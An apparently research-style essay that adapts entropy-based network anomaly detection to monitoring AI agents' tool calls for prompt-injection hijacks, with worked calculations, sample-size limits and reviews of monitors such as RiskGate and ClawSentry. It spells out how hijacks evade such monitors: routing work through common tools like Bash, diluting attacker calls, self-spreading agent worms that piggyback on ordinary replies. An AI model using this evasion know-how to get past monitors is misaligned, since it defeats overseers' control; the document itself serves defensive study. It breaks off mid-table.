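In the other defence, the monitor groups values at random before it calculates their entropy. Callegari, Giordano and Pagano do this in *An Information-Theoretic Method for the Detection of Anomalies in Network Traffic*, using functions that an attacker would not normally know.

In the earlier traffic, 80% of packets were on port 80, 15% on port 25 and 5% on port 4899. If the monitor puts ports 80 and 25 in one group and port 4899 in another, the groups hold 95% and 5% of packets, and the entropy is 0.29 bits. After ports 80 and 4899 swap shares, the same groups hold 20% and 80%, and the entropy rises to 0.72 bits, so the monitor can detect the swap. It would miss the swap if it grouped ports 80 and 4899 together, because that group holds 85% of packets before and after. A monitor therefore needs several random groupings.

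The detector built by Callegari and colleagues works on 15-minute recordings:

1. For each destination address, it counts the bytes, packets or flows received.
2. It assigns each address at random to one of 512 buckets, and does this 16 times with different random functions. Every address is thus part of 16 different mixtures of traffic.
3. Within each bucket, it builds a histogram of the counts from step 1. A second random function decides which of 96 bins each count belongs to.
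4. It compares the entropy of each histogram with that of the same bucket in the last recording that seemed normal.
5. It raises an alarm if at least 8 of the 16 assignments contain a bucket whose entropy has changed by more than a threshold. It can then work backwards from the buckets to the addresses responsible.

The random bins also avoid a problem with bins of equal width, which would have put almost every address in one recording into the first bin. Half of those addresses received at most 122 bytes, while the largest total was over 131 million.

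Callegari and colleagues tested the detector on traffic between Japan and the United States. In favourable cases, where four other detectors had all flagged an anomaly of unknown type, Shannon entropy gave an AUROC of 0.92 with packet counts and 0.90 with byte counts. With byte counts, the AUROC was 0.75 for all anomalies in the data and 0.48, no better than guessing, for known kinds of attack. The researchers attribute the last result to the small number of known attacks in the data, and point out that pattern-matching tools can catch those. They consider an attack that imitates the normal entropy infeasible against random groupings, but they did not test one.

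Relative entropy did badly for Callegari and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54, although it had worked well for Gu and colleagues. The difference may lie in the baseline and the categories. Gu and colleagues fitted their baseline to an hour of cleaned traffic sorted into meaningful classes of ports. Callegari and colleagues compared each histogram with a single earlier one, and they assigned values to bins at random, so 1,000 bytes and 1,001 bytes went into unrelated bins. Two normal recordings could then differ greatly bin by bin while having similar entropies.

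### Entropy in detectors of 2026

Recent work mostly uses entropy as one of many inputs to a trained classifier, and its contribution is usually modest. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* added 7 to 12 entropy-based features to conventional traffic statistics on four public datasets. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by at most 0.09 percentage points. Entropy features alone did worse than conventional ones on all four datasets, by up to 4 points. The researchers estimated these entropies from summary statistics of single flows, with addresses and ports removed, so the test is weak evidence about the distributions that the Abilene detector used.

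More worryingly, a classifier they trained on Monday to Thursday of one dataset did poorly on Friday's traffic, which contained floods and port scans. Using both entropy and conventional features, it had an AUROC of 0.86 but detected only 8% of the attacks, because the scores of most attacks had fallen below the threshold set during training. Entropy alone had a lower AUROC, 0.65, but detected 36% to 51% of the attacks in each part of the port-scan period, compared with 10% to 25% for the conventional features.

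*On the Impact of Entropy-based Features* (Mundstock, Quevedo and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger benefit. Entropy features reduced a classifier's false-positive rate from 48% to 37%, which is still far too high for practical use. But missed attacks rose from 160 to 489, out of about 151,500, and the running time more than doubled. Raising the alarm threshold would also have reduced false alarms and increased missed attacks. Both classifiers used their default thresholds, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from entropy.

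Reported results can also depend heavily on how researchers split their data. *XAI-SDN* reports a false-positive rate of 0.05% when it trains on earlier traffic and tests on later traffic. Across ten random splits, the rate averaged 5.77%, which the paper describes as more representative. Floods made up 99% of the traffic in the dataset, so there were few benign flows to test on.

*Cyber Dynamics I* tested most directly what entropy lacks. It started with the entropies of several fields and added other measures in stages: the amount of activity, its variability, the structure of who communicates with whom, how persistent those connections are, and how far traffic has moved from a benign baseline. It scored each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare attacks are. On one dataset, the best entropy-only detector scored 0.77 with one-minute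 windows, and the full set scored 0.79. On the other, the clearest gain came from adding structure, such as one machine contacting many others or the same pair communicating repeatedly. Measuring the entropy of each field separately misses these relations.

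## How would the method be applied to tool calls?

A monitor for an agent needs the same parts as a traffic monitor: a field to count, a window to count it over, a baseline, a statistic and a threshold. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, already defines an operation for running a tool and an identifier for the conversation it belongs to. A monitor could use these to pick out an agent's tool calls and group them into sessions.

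### Packets, ports and tools

Each part of a traffic record has a rough counterpart in an agent's log:

| Network traffic | Tool calls | Where the analogy breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Packet | One tool call | One packet rarely does harm, but one call can send a contract to a stranger |
| Destination port | Tool name | A scanner has to try unusual ports, but a hijacked agent can work with its usual tools |
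| Destination address | Recipient, file path or web address | The log may omit these, and innocent work often involves new ones |
| Source address | The agent and its user | A hijacked agent is still the same agent, so this field stays the same |
| Number of bytes | Size of the result | The attacker may have written part of the result |
| Flow | Session | Packets in a flow share addresses and ports, but a session can involve many tools and targets |
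| Traffic on one route in five minutes | One agent's calls on one type of task in a window | Agents make far fewer calls than a network carries packets |

Because a hijack does not change the source, the monitor loses one of the four fields that the Abilene detector used.

The monitor also has far fewer events to count than it would on a network. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found a median of 25 tool calls per session. A few very long sessions raised the mean to 101, and 1% of sessions had more than about 1,400 calls. A session could include several user requests, but at least half contained only one. A monitor will therefore often have to judge a session from a few dozen events.

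### What to count

Tool names are the simplest feature. SyFI TraceLab, the same project's website, gives counts for a larger collection of sessions, and a few tools dominate:

| Claude Code tool | Calls | Codex tool | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 159,000 | exec_command | 252,000 |
| Read | 64,000 | write_stdin | 76,000 |
| Edit | 37,000 | exec | 47,000 |
| Top three as a share of all calls | 85.0% | Top three as a share of all calls | 85.3% |

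Bash and exec_command both run shell commands, which are typed instructions for starting and combining programs. Bash accounts for about 52% of Claude Code's calls. If we merge the tools outside the top three into one group, the entropy of Claude Code's tool names is about 1.7 bits.

This concentration should make the baseline fairly steady, but it also helps hide an attack that uses the most common tool. As with packets, each occurrence of a rare value adds more to the entropy than an occurrence of a common one. A call to a tool that the agent uses once in a thousand calls contributes about 10 bits, while a call to Bash contributes less than 1. If a hijacked coding agent does the attacker's work through Bash, the monitor counts each of those calls as another ordinary Bash call.

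A single "shell" label also covers very different actions. On the website, 423,280 of 743,819 calls (56.9%) ran shell commands, and these commands started 1,235 different programs. Claude Code's shell calls ran an average of 5.6 programs each, and 84.2% ran two or more. Most of this was routine work, such as searching text files and printing progress messages. But a monitor that has only the tool name would count a text search, a deletion and an upload as the same event.

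SyFI TraceLab also demonstrates a partial remedy. Its software reduces each command to the names of the programs it runs, without their arguments. For example, a command that checks the state of some code, searches a file and shows the first ten matches becomes "git && grep | head". The software could name every program in 98.9% of calls. A monitor could count these names instead of "Bash", and the company wouldn't have to store the private text. However, the names wouldn't show where data was going. If a hijacked agent used git to send code to a stranger's server instead of the company's, the recorded name would be the same.

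Other labels can also be too coarse. The website's counts group all MCP tools under one name, which is reasonable for a chart, but a monitor that did this could not tell a mailbox tool from a database tool.

Sometimes the defender wants a coarse feature, such as whether a call reads or writes, because an injected instruction often asks an agent that was reading to send or change something. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, sorts tools into read-only, limited-write, system-interaction and high-danger groups, and classifies shell calls by the content of the command. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, divides them into perception, reasoning and action. It classifies each tool separately, since one server may offer both read and write tools.

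These groups also still apply when a company adds or renames tools. A detector that depends on exact names can then fail badly. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki hid every tool name from a detector that had learned from those names, and its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

Recipients and file paths are closer to what an attacker wants to change, but they are part of the arguments. OpenTelemetry makes recording messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that companies with this concern store the text separately and keep only a reference in the log. It also lets a company run its own code on the text and add fields to the record. That code could log only the domain of each recipient, such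 as "supplier.com", or the top folder of each file path. Domains and folders are probably better features than full addresses and paths, because a coding agent opens new files all day.

The monitor counts pairs of consecutive calls to calculate the conditional entropy of the next tool given the current one. It also needs to group result sizes into bins. It makes sense for each bin to cover twice the range of the one before, since a result can be a single word or a whole document.

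### Whose normal?

A baseline that mixes several agents describes none of them well. In the data on the TraceLab website, Codex and Claude Code use different programs to do much the same work on files. The text-editing program sed accounts for 25.0% of the programs Codex runs, while Claude Code relies more on grep (14.3%) and head (8.5%). If a team switched from one agent to the other, the monitor would register a large change from a shared baseline even without an attack.

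The normal pattern of tool calls also depends on the task. An agent sending a newsletter should call send_email many times, while an agent summarising a contract should call it rarely or never. *MI9* (2025), a framework for supervising agents, therefore compares behaviour with a baseline for the agent's current goal. In one scenario, an agent that monitors trading limits starts issuing fewer alerts while its stated goal stays the same, and the framework flags the drop for human review.

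The difficulty with a separate baseline for every agent and task is that some of them will have very little data. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, deal with this by blending the distribution for one segment of activity with the distribution for all activity:

*q*_mix = λ*q*_segment + (1 − λ)*q*_all, where λ = *N*/(*N* + 300)

and *N* is the number of tool calls recorded for the segment. Suppose half the calls in the newsletter task are sends, compared with 20% over all tasks. After 100 newsletter calls, λ is 0.25, and the blended baseline expects 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 20% = 27.5% sends. After 300 calls, the two distributions count equally. The value of 300 is a rule of thumb, and Marín and Chaudhary advise companies to adjust it using their own data. Until the newsletter task has built up some history, the monitor will tend to find ordinary newsletters suspicious.

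### Sixty extra emails

Suppose the office manager's agent normally makes 200 calls across four tools in a window. A hijack then makes it send 60 more emails.

| Tool | Baseline share | Normal calls | Calls with the hijack | New share | Term in the relative entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | 40% | 80 | 80 | 30.8% | −0.1165 |
| read | 30% | 60 | 60 | 23.1% | −0.0873 |
| send | 20% | 40 | 100 | 38.5% | +0.3629 |
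| calendar | 10% | 20 | 20 | 7.7% | −0.0291 |
| Total | 100% | 200 | 260 | 100% | 0.1300 |

The number of sends more than doubles, but the entropy falls only from 1.846 to 1.826 bits. This 0.02-bit drop is about half the typical chance variation for this many calls, so an entropy threshold would almost certainly miss it.

The entropy changes so little because the extra emails first raise it and then lower it. Sends were less common than searches and reads, so the first extra emails make the distribution more even, and the entropy rises to about 1.87 bits. Then sends become the most common call and the entropy falls. After 47 extra emails, it is back at almost exactly 1.846 bits.

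The relative entropy is 0.130 bits. To decide whether that is a lot, we can convert it to the G statistic, a standard measure of how badly a set of counts fits an expected distribution:

*G* = 2*ND*,

where *N* is the number of calls and *D* is the relative entropy in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so *D* = 0.130 × 0.693 = 0.0901 and *G* = 2 × 260 × 0.0901, or about 47.

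If each call were an independent draw from the baseline, *G* would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of tools, and would exceed 16.3 in one window in 1,000. The value of 47 is far above that threshold. The positive term in the table is the one for send, so send is the tool responsible.

The calculation assumes that tool calls are independent, but a read usually follows a search, so the true false-alarm rate could be well above 0.1%. It also assumes that we know the baseline shares exactly. If we had estimated them from a single earlier window of 200 calls, a test that allowed for errors in both windows would give a *G* of 18.7, only slightly above the threshold.

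A plain count would also catch this hijack, because the agent normally sends 40 emails per window and has now sent 100. By default, *ClawSentry* raises its risk score when an agent calls one tool 20 times in a minute, and raises it further for 10 calls in five seconds. If the hijacked agent sent its emails quickly enough, these rules would raise the score without a baseline.

Relative entropy has some advantages over a count. The defender doesn't need to guess which tool an attacker will use. Relative entropy also allows for busy days. If the agent makes 400 calls in the usual proportions, including 80 emails, the relative entropy is still zero. But a monitor that tracked each tool's share of calls separately would have much the same advantages, and its alarms would be easier to explain.

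### The effect of the window and the field

The relative entropy produced by the same 60 emails depends on the window. In a day with 2,000 normal calls, it is only 0.002 bits, with a *G* of 6.8, which is too low for an alarm. If the window covers the last 200 calls and the agent sends the emails one after another, it reaches 0.21 bits. A short window is therefore better for detecting a burst, and a long one for detecting a slow change that continues all day. Some sessions have 25 calls and others over 1,000. A window with a fixed number of calls avoids this problem, but it can combine the end of one task with the start of the next.

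The choice of field can matter even more. Suppose 30 of the 40 normal emails go to colleagues, two go to each of five suppliers, and all 60 hijacked emails go to one unfamiliar domain. That domain's baseline share is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the relative entropy is infinite. The usual fix is smoothing, which gives unseen values a small share of the baseline. If we add to the baseline one imaginary email to "any other domain", the relative entropy of the recipients is 2.26 bits, about 17 times the figure for tool names.

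A list of known recipients would work even better, because it would flag the first of the 60 emails. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security monitoring, uses similar rules. During a learning period, the rules record which values occur with each person, device or program. They then flag new combinations, such as a program contacting a new outside destination. Such a rule would also flag the manager's first email to a new law firm.

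Rare values also make the chi-squared threshold unreliable. Marín and Chaudhary instead find the threshold by simulation:

1. Take the baseline distribution and draw 200 imaginary tool calls from it at random.
2. Calculate the relative entropy between these calls and the baseline.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and set the threshold so that only the chosen share of the simulated windows exceeds it.

For the four-tool agent and a rate of 0.5%, the threshold would be about 0.046 bits. The simulation treats the calls as independent, so the first caveat above still applies. A defender could get a more realistic threshold by running the monitor on real windows that people had checked for attacks.

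Each additional feature adds another chance of a false alarm. Marín and Chaudhary monitor two distributions, one of transaction outcomes and one of tool calls, and want the two together to cause a false alarm in at most 1% of windows, so they allow each a rate of 0.5%. With six features, each would be allowed only about 0.17%. This would require higher thresholds, which would make the monitor less sensitive to a change in any one feature.

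### Existing proposals

Marín and Chaudhary's RiskGate is the closest existing design to a traffic monitor for tool calls. It calculates relative entropy over the last 200 calls. Its automatic adjustments can only make the thresholds stricter, so an attacker cannot gradually train it to tolerate more, but a person has to step in when it becomes too strict. Marín and Chaudhary work through two attack scenarios mathematically and leave measuring its performance to later work.

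RiskGate does not rely on relative entropy to catch everything. One of the paper's examples is five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Each is unremarkable by itself, but together they suggest an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. RiskGate uses a separate component for this case, which looks for known sequences.

Commercial services also monitor agents' behaviour. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the company's service uses an agent's activity data to detect tool misuse, including indirect prompt injection.

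Much of the other work is about agents whose behaviour deteriorates over time rather than agents under attack. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures of stability into one index. One is a chi-squared test on how often the agent uses each tool, which usually gives nearly the same result as the G statistic. Another is the relative entropy of the values the agent passes to each tool, which could in principle include recipients. The paper reports results only from simulations, and its baseline is the first 20 interactions of each workflow, which is very few. If each interaction involved one tool call, a tool the agent normally uses for 5% of its calls would be missing from the baseline in about a third of cases.

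Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, stays closest to plain Shannon entropy. The framework has three main measures:

- Action entropy describes the mix of all the agent's steps, including planning and answering.
- Tool entropy describes the mix of tools.
- Trajectory entropy treats each complete sequence of steps as one value, so it is zero if the agent always follows the same path.

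Arigbabu first applied the measures to 72 synthetic runs, in which four types of agent each performed six tasks three times. An agent that could only search had a tool entropy of 0 but a trajectory entropy of 1.53 bits, because it searched a varying number of times or at different points. The two measures can therefore respond to different changes. Arigbabu then applied them to six runs of a real agent that plans courses of study, three in each of two software frameworks. Tool entropy was exactly 2 bits in both frameworks, and trajectory entropy was 0. Arigbabu acknowledges that this agreement means little, because the software had converted both sets of runs to the same planning steps.

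Neither test included an attack. Arigbabu treats entropy as a reason to inspect a run, not as a conclusion about it, and suggests, for example, flagging a sudden rise in tool entropy on tasks that have always used one retrieval tool. Entropy is well suited to that case. If an agent has only ever searched, its tool entropy is 0, and five emails among 200 searches raise it to 0.17 bits. Only the emails could have caused that rise. The four-tool agent's entropy, by contrast, barely changed after 60 emails. However, a rule against unfamiliar tools would have flagged the single-tool agent's first email.

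*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) studies agents that drift from their original behaviour while obeying every rule. In the main simulation, an agent chose among six tools for 300 steps. From step 50, it gradually moved from reading data to writing and sending it. Between the first 50 steps and the last 50, the share of calls to the two reading tools fell from 72% to 26%, and the share to the ordinary writing and sending tools rose from 20% to 70%.

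A rule checker flagged none of the 300 steps, but it could not have flagged any, because the forbidden tools were not among the six that the agent could use. The result illustrates the problem but doesn't test any real set of rules. The published shares for each tool are more informative. The entropy of the tool names fell only from 2.07 to 2.00 bits because, as with the 60 emails, the tools had mostly swapped shares. The relative entropy between the two periods was much larger, at about 1.02 bits.

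Fernandez's own detector adds three quantities: a symmetric variant of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average riskiness of the tools, and the number of times agents had delegated the task. It raised an alarm at step 256, 206 steps after the drift began. In a second scenario, where agents delegated tasks down an increasingly long chain, it took 80 steps. These tests measured the delay before an alarm, not the rate of false alarms.

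The simulation also compared a baseline frozen at the start with one that kept updating from the agent's recent history. The score from the updating baseline peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by the end, because the baseline had begun to include the new behaviour. The frozen detector's final score was lower, at 0.217, but the two scores measure different things, so this doesn't show which was better. A frozen baseline, by contrast, will eventually flag every legitimate change in the agent's work. Updating the baseline only with sessions that someone has checked might be a sensible compromise.

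Hijacking can change an agent's behaviour in a single step, unlike the drift in these simulations. Fernandez notes that a prompt injection could cause such a jump and that the paper's guarantees about detection time would not then apply. To reduce noise, the detector averages its score over recent steps, with a weight of 0.15 on the newest. It therefore takes roughly seven steps to register most of a sudden change, but the contract hijack was over after one step.

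## How many tool calls are needed before a shift shows?

The session with the contract hijack had only four calls. Network monitors rarely have so little data. A monitor on an average Abilene route would have about 6,000 observations in five minutes even if it recorded only one packet in 100, whereas a median TraceLab session has 25 tool calls.

Sessions can be shorter still. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 synthetic sessions with a label on every step. The sessions have 3 to 11 steps, with a mean of 5.67, and the attacked ones contain 2.23 hijacked steps on average. In one type of attack, the agent continues the user's task and inserts exactly one hijacked step. A language model wrote the sessions to a specification that fixed their approximate length, so they illustrate what a monitor might face but don't measure real use.

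### Error in the entropy estimate

A monitor must estimate the entropy of an agent's long-run tool calls from each tool's share of calls in the current window. This estimate differs from the true value in two ways.

The first is random variation. A result in *Some asymptotic behaviors for the plug-in estimator of entropy* (Miao and Yu, 2024) implies that the standard error for *n* independent calls is approximately σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of log₂(1/*p*) over the agent's calls. In the four-tool baseline (40% search, 30% read, 20% send and 10% calendar), σ is 0.61 bits, so the standard error is about 0.04 bits at 200 calls and 0.25 bits at six.

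The estimate is also too low on average, because a small sample tends to miss rare values. With a single call, the calculated entropy is always zero. A standard correction, described in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022), adds (*K* − 1)/(2*n*) nats for a field with *K* possible values and a sample of *n* calls. With four tools, the correction is 0.01 bits at 200 calls and 0.36 bits at six.

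Both formulas are meant for large samples and somewhat understate the error at six calls. Six calls to four tools can produce only 84 combinations of counts, so we can calculate the exact values. The average calculated entropy is 1.42 bits, 0.42 below the true 1.85, and the standard deviation is 0.35. About one ordinary six-call session in seven has an entropy of 0.92 bits or less. If a monitor compared ordinary six-call sessions with the long-run figure, most would appear suspiciously concentrated.

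Comparing each session with others of the same length removes the bias, but not the random variation. Relative entropy is also biased in short sessions, but upward. Benign six-call sessions average 0.42 bits of relative entropy from their own baseline, whereas the hijack with 60 extra emails produced only 0.13 bits over 260 calls.

Fields with many values need far more data. The correction depends on *K*, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) proves that the simple estimate is reliable only if the number of observations is much larger than the number of possible values. Recipients and file paths will often fail to meet this condition, since a few values are very common and a great many occur once. For some distributions of this kind, *Asymptotic bias of the plug-in Shannon entropy estimator* (Hashino and Tsukuda, 2026) shows that the bias shrinks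 more slowly than 1/*n*. In the middle of the range studied, halving the bias takes roughly four times as much data.

Short sessions also bias estimates of conditional entropy downward, because it depends on pairs of consecutive calls. Four tools make 16 possible pairs. If all of them can occur, a 25-call session gives an estimate about 0.36 bits too low, so the order of calls looks more predictable than it is. Linguists have made this kind of error with much larger samples. When Arora and colleagues repeated a study of the link between the gender of nouns and the adjectives used with them, a better estimator nearly halved the apparent strength of the link.

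### Stein's lemma

Suppose the defender knows both the baseline *P* and the distribution *Q* that a hijack would produce, and wants the best possible test between them. Stein's lemma, which *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) states and proves, gives the rate at which such a test improves with more data. If we hold the share of missed hijacks below some fixed level, the lowest achievable false-alarm probability after *n* independent calls behaves like

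2^(−*nD*(*Q*‖*P*)),

where *D*(*Q*‖*P*) is the relative entropy in bits. More exactly, −(1/*n*) log₂ of that probability approaches *D*(*Q*‖*P*) as *n* grows.

Each call supplies *D* bits of evidence on average, and every bit halves the chance of a false alarm. A one-in-a-million false-alarm rate takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. With 60 extra sends among 260 calls, each call supplies 0.13 bits, so the test needs 20/0.13, or about 150 calls.

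If the attacker's sends are only 1% of all calls, the test needs about 70,000. The table applies the same calculation to other shares.

| Attacker's share of calls | Sends as a share of all calls | Relative entropy (bits) | Calls needed | Hijacked steps among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (60 of 260) | 38.5% | 0.13 | 150 | 35 |
| 10% | 28% | 0.026 | 750 | 75 |
| 5% | 24% | 0.0069 | 2,900 | 145 |
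| 1% | 20.8% | 0.00029 | 70,000 | 700 |
| 0.1% | 20.08% | 0.0000029 | 6.9 million | 6,900 |

The last column is worrying because a diluted attack completes more hijacked steps before there is enough evidence to detect it, in addition to taking longer to detect.

### Why the number grows as the inverse square

Let ε be the attacker's share of all calls and *a_i* the share of the attacker's calls that go to tool *i*. The mixture is then

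*q_i* = (1 − ε)*p_i* + ε*a_i* = *p_i*(1 + ε*r_i*), where *r_i* = *a_i*/*p_i* − 1.

Putting this into the formula for relative entropy, in nats, gives

*D* = Σ *p_i*(1 + ε*r_i*) ln(1 + ε*r_i*).

When *x* is small, (1 + *x*) ln(1 + *x*) is close to *x* + *x*²/2, so

*D* ≈ ε Σ *p_i r_i* + (ε²/2) Σ *p_i r_i*².

The first sum is zero because the shares must add up to one, so the changes cancel. Only the term in ε² remains. Halving the attacker's share therefore cuts the evidence per call to a quarter, and the test needs four times as many calls.

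If every call the attacker makes is a send, *r* is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4 for send and −1 for the other tools. The second sum is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4, so *D* ≈ 2ε² nats. One in a million corresponds to 13.8 nats, so the number of calls needed is about 13.8/(2ε²) = 6.9/ε². At ε = 1% this gives 69,000, close to the exact figure in the table.

Less formally, after *n* calls the attacker has added about ε*n* sends, while the ordinary number of sends varies by an amount proportional to √*n*. The extra sends stand out only if ε*n* exceeds some multiple of √*n*, so *n* must exceed some multiple of 1/ε².

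The second sum is larger for rarer tools. If the attacker's 1% of calls went to a tool that the agent normally uses once in 1,000 calls, the test would need only about 840 calls, eight or nine of them hijacked.

### What the calculation assumes

Stein's lemma describes what happens as *n* grows without limit. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, warn that such results offer no concrete guarantee for a finite sample, whereas *On the Exponential Approximation of Type II Error Probability* (2019) presents the exponential formula as a useful guide in practice. In the 60-send case, the formula is a fair guide but slightly optimistic. The best test in that case is to count sends, since the other tools stay in the same proportions to one another. At 153 calls, a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate would require a threshold of 57 sends, and the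 test would catch about two thirds of hijacks. Catching 95% would take about 240 calls.

The formula does not matter for a very short session. If the calls were independent, six sends in a row would occur by chance in one benign six-call session in 15,600, which is too often to trigger an alarm set at one in a million. The evidence would have to build up over many sessions. If every six-call session contained one hijacked send, the test would need about 280 calls, or 47 sessions.

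Dependence between calls also raises the number of calls needed. If calls came in identical pairs, 200 calls would contain only 100 independent observations, so the test would need twice as many calls. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) compares estimators for data in which each value depends on the one before. Such estimators can improve the entropy estimate, but they don't increase the number of independent observations.

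The defender doesn't know *Q* either, so the monitor has to check for a rise or fall in any of four tools, which takes roughly a quarter more calls than counting sends alone. With 100 tools and the same baseline share for sends, it would take three to four times as many calls as counting sends. The defender also has to estimate the baseline from data, and if that data includes no more calls than the window being tested, the number needed roughly doubles.

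An example in Pensia and colleagues implies that a hijack is much harder to notice when it stops an action than when it introduces a new one. Suppose a hijack introduces a value that never occurs in benign activity, in 1% of calls. The first occurrence is enough to detect the hijack, and it arrives after about 100 calls on average. Now suppose the hijack instead suppresses a fraud check that normally makes up 1% of calls. A benign agent would sometimes make 100 calls without a fraud check, and the probability of it making none falls to one in a million only after almost 1,400 calls.

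### How much benign runs vary

All of this assumes that the baseline is a fixed distribution and that only an attack would make the agent depart from it. In practice, an agent may do the same task differently each time.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, measured how much an agent's action probabilities changed when tasks were repeated, as part of a project on marking an agent's choices with a hidden identifier. At each step, the agent listed its possible next actions and gave a probability for each. The researchers compared the lists between runs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which takes the average of two distributions and calculates how far each one lies from it, in relative entropy. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and at most 1 bit.

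| Environment | Model | First step | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench (calls to online services) | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The runs began alike and then diverged, because an early difference in what the agent did changed what it saw next. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower figure for ToolBench to its narrower choice of actions. That is plausible, but the two environments also used different models, so we can't tell from the data whether the choice of actions or the model explains the lower figure.

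For comparison, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the four-tool baseline and the window with 60 extra emails is only 0.03 bits. AgentMark's figures are not equivalent to this one because they concern the probabilities at single steps, and much of that variation would average out over a long window. But within one session, the ordinary variation between runs could easily be larger than the effect of a hijack.

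### When the baseline moves

More data reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the agent's normal behaviour has changed. An attacker who makes 1% of calls raises sends from 20% of calls to 20.8%. A manager who writes slightly more email than last month can have the same effect. With 70,000 calls, a monitor could establish that the change was real, but not what caused it.

An agent that runs ten 25-call sessions a day would need 280 days to make that many calls, and someone would probably update its model, instructions or tools in that time.

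Changing the model can greatly affect session length. On ToolBench, Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Chat took an average of 6.7 steps to complete a task successfully, while Gemini 2.0 Flash took 2.66. If a company switched from one to the other, all its session-length baselines would immediately be wrong.

The wording of a tool's output may also matter. In another test, the researchers reworded what the agent observed in ALFWorld without changing the meaning, and the agent chose the same action in only 49% of 2,326 steps. Some of the disagreement may come from AgentMark's random draws, which depended on the exact text of the observation. But the agent's stated probabilities also changed, and the relative entropy between the original and reworded versions averaged 3.2. The researchers intended this as a stress test, and a software update would rarely reword everything. Still, the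 result suggests that a developer could shift the baseline just by tidying a tool's messages.

It is sensible to log the versions of the model, instructions and tools with every call, and to start a new baseline when one of them changes. Each new baseline starts with very little data, but a company with many agents on the same version could collect enough sooner by combining their calls.

### Pooling many agents

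Suppose 1,000 email agents each make 25 calls a day, with the usual four-tool proportions. An attacker sends the same email to all of their users, and each agent obeys it by sending one extra message. One extra send in 26 calls is undetectable in a single agent's log. The pooled log contains 1,000 extra sends among 26,000 calls, or 3.8%. At that share, a one-in-a-million test needs about 4,800 calls, and the pooled log has more than five times that many.

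Pooling hides an attack that affects only one agent. The 60 extra emails would give a *G* statistic of about 0.07 instead of 47 if that agent's window were pooled with those of 999 unaffected agents, and chance alone produces about 3.

The inverse-square result shows when pooling logs helps. Suppose an injection affects *k* of *M* similar agents equally. Pooling all *M* logs multiplies the number of calls by *M* and the attacker's share of them by *k*/*M*. The evidence is proportional to the number of calls times the square of the share, so it changes by a factor of *M* × (*k*/*M*)² = *k*²/*M*. Pooling therefore gives stronger evidence than one affected agent's log only if *k* is greater than √*M*, or about 32 of 1,000 agents. For the pooled evidence to reach one in a million when each hijacked agent makes one extra send, the attack would have to hijack about 420 of the 1,000.

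A company could run both kinds of monitor, but this would cause more false alarms. It could also adapt the subspace method, with separate columns for each agent instead of each network route. That would dilute the signal less than pooling all the counts. However, the method relied on plenty of traffic on every route in each time window, and most agents would make only a handful of calls in five minutes.

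Pooling would be most useful against injections that spread from agent to agent, as worms do between computers. Researchers have built several, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises the early ones. Morris II spread through emails that AI assistants retrieved and forwarded, and Prompt Infection passed from agent to agent within one system. In Agent Smith, a single malicious image in one agent's memory spread through conversations between pairs of agents to almost all of a simulated population of up to a million. The same paper examined 15 academic designs for trading systems and found that 10 pass free text between agents, the kind of channel these attacks use.

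More recent work has moved closer to software that people use. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spread between agents built on different production frameworks, without any human action, through files the agents kept. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the planted instruction stays in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session. These are research demonstrations, and they don't show that such worms are circulating.

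Exponential growth leaves a pooled monitor little time. If the number of hijacked agents started at one and doubled every round, it would pass the 420 in the example in the ninth round and include every agent by the tenth. Monitoring a field that concentrates the evidence, such as the recipient address, would give an earlier warning. Several agents writing to the same previously unknown address on the same day would be suspicious well before the share of sends had shifted.

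A worm also doesn't have to add any tool calls. An agent infected by *AgentWorm* can attach the planted instruction to replies it would have sent anyway. Its messages would get longer, which a monitor of message sizes might detect. But the number of calls to each tool would stay the same in every agent, so pooling the counts across agents would not reveal the infection.

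## Can a hijacked agent leave the distribution unchanged?

A hijacked agent can leave the distribution of its tool calls unchanged, as agents infected by *AgentWorm* can. Other hijacks change the distribution, but often by much less than it varies on an ordinary day. The size of the change depends on what the attacker needs the agent to do differently.

### Four kinds of hijack

In a normal window, the office manager's agent makes 80 searches, 60 reads, 40 sends and 20 calendar calls. The table shows how four hijacks would change those counts.

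| What the hijack changes | Example | Search, read, send, calendar | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The agent deletes a file, which it has never done before | 80, 60, 40, 20, plus one deletion | Depends on the smoothing |
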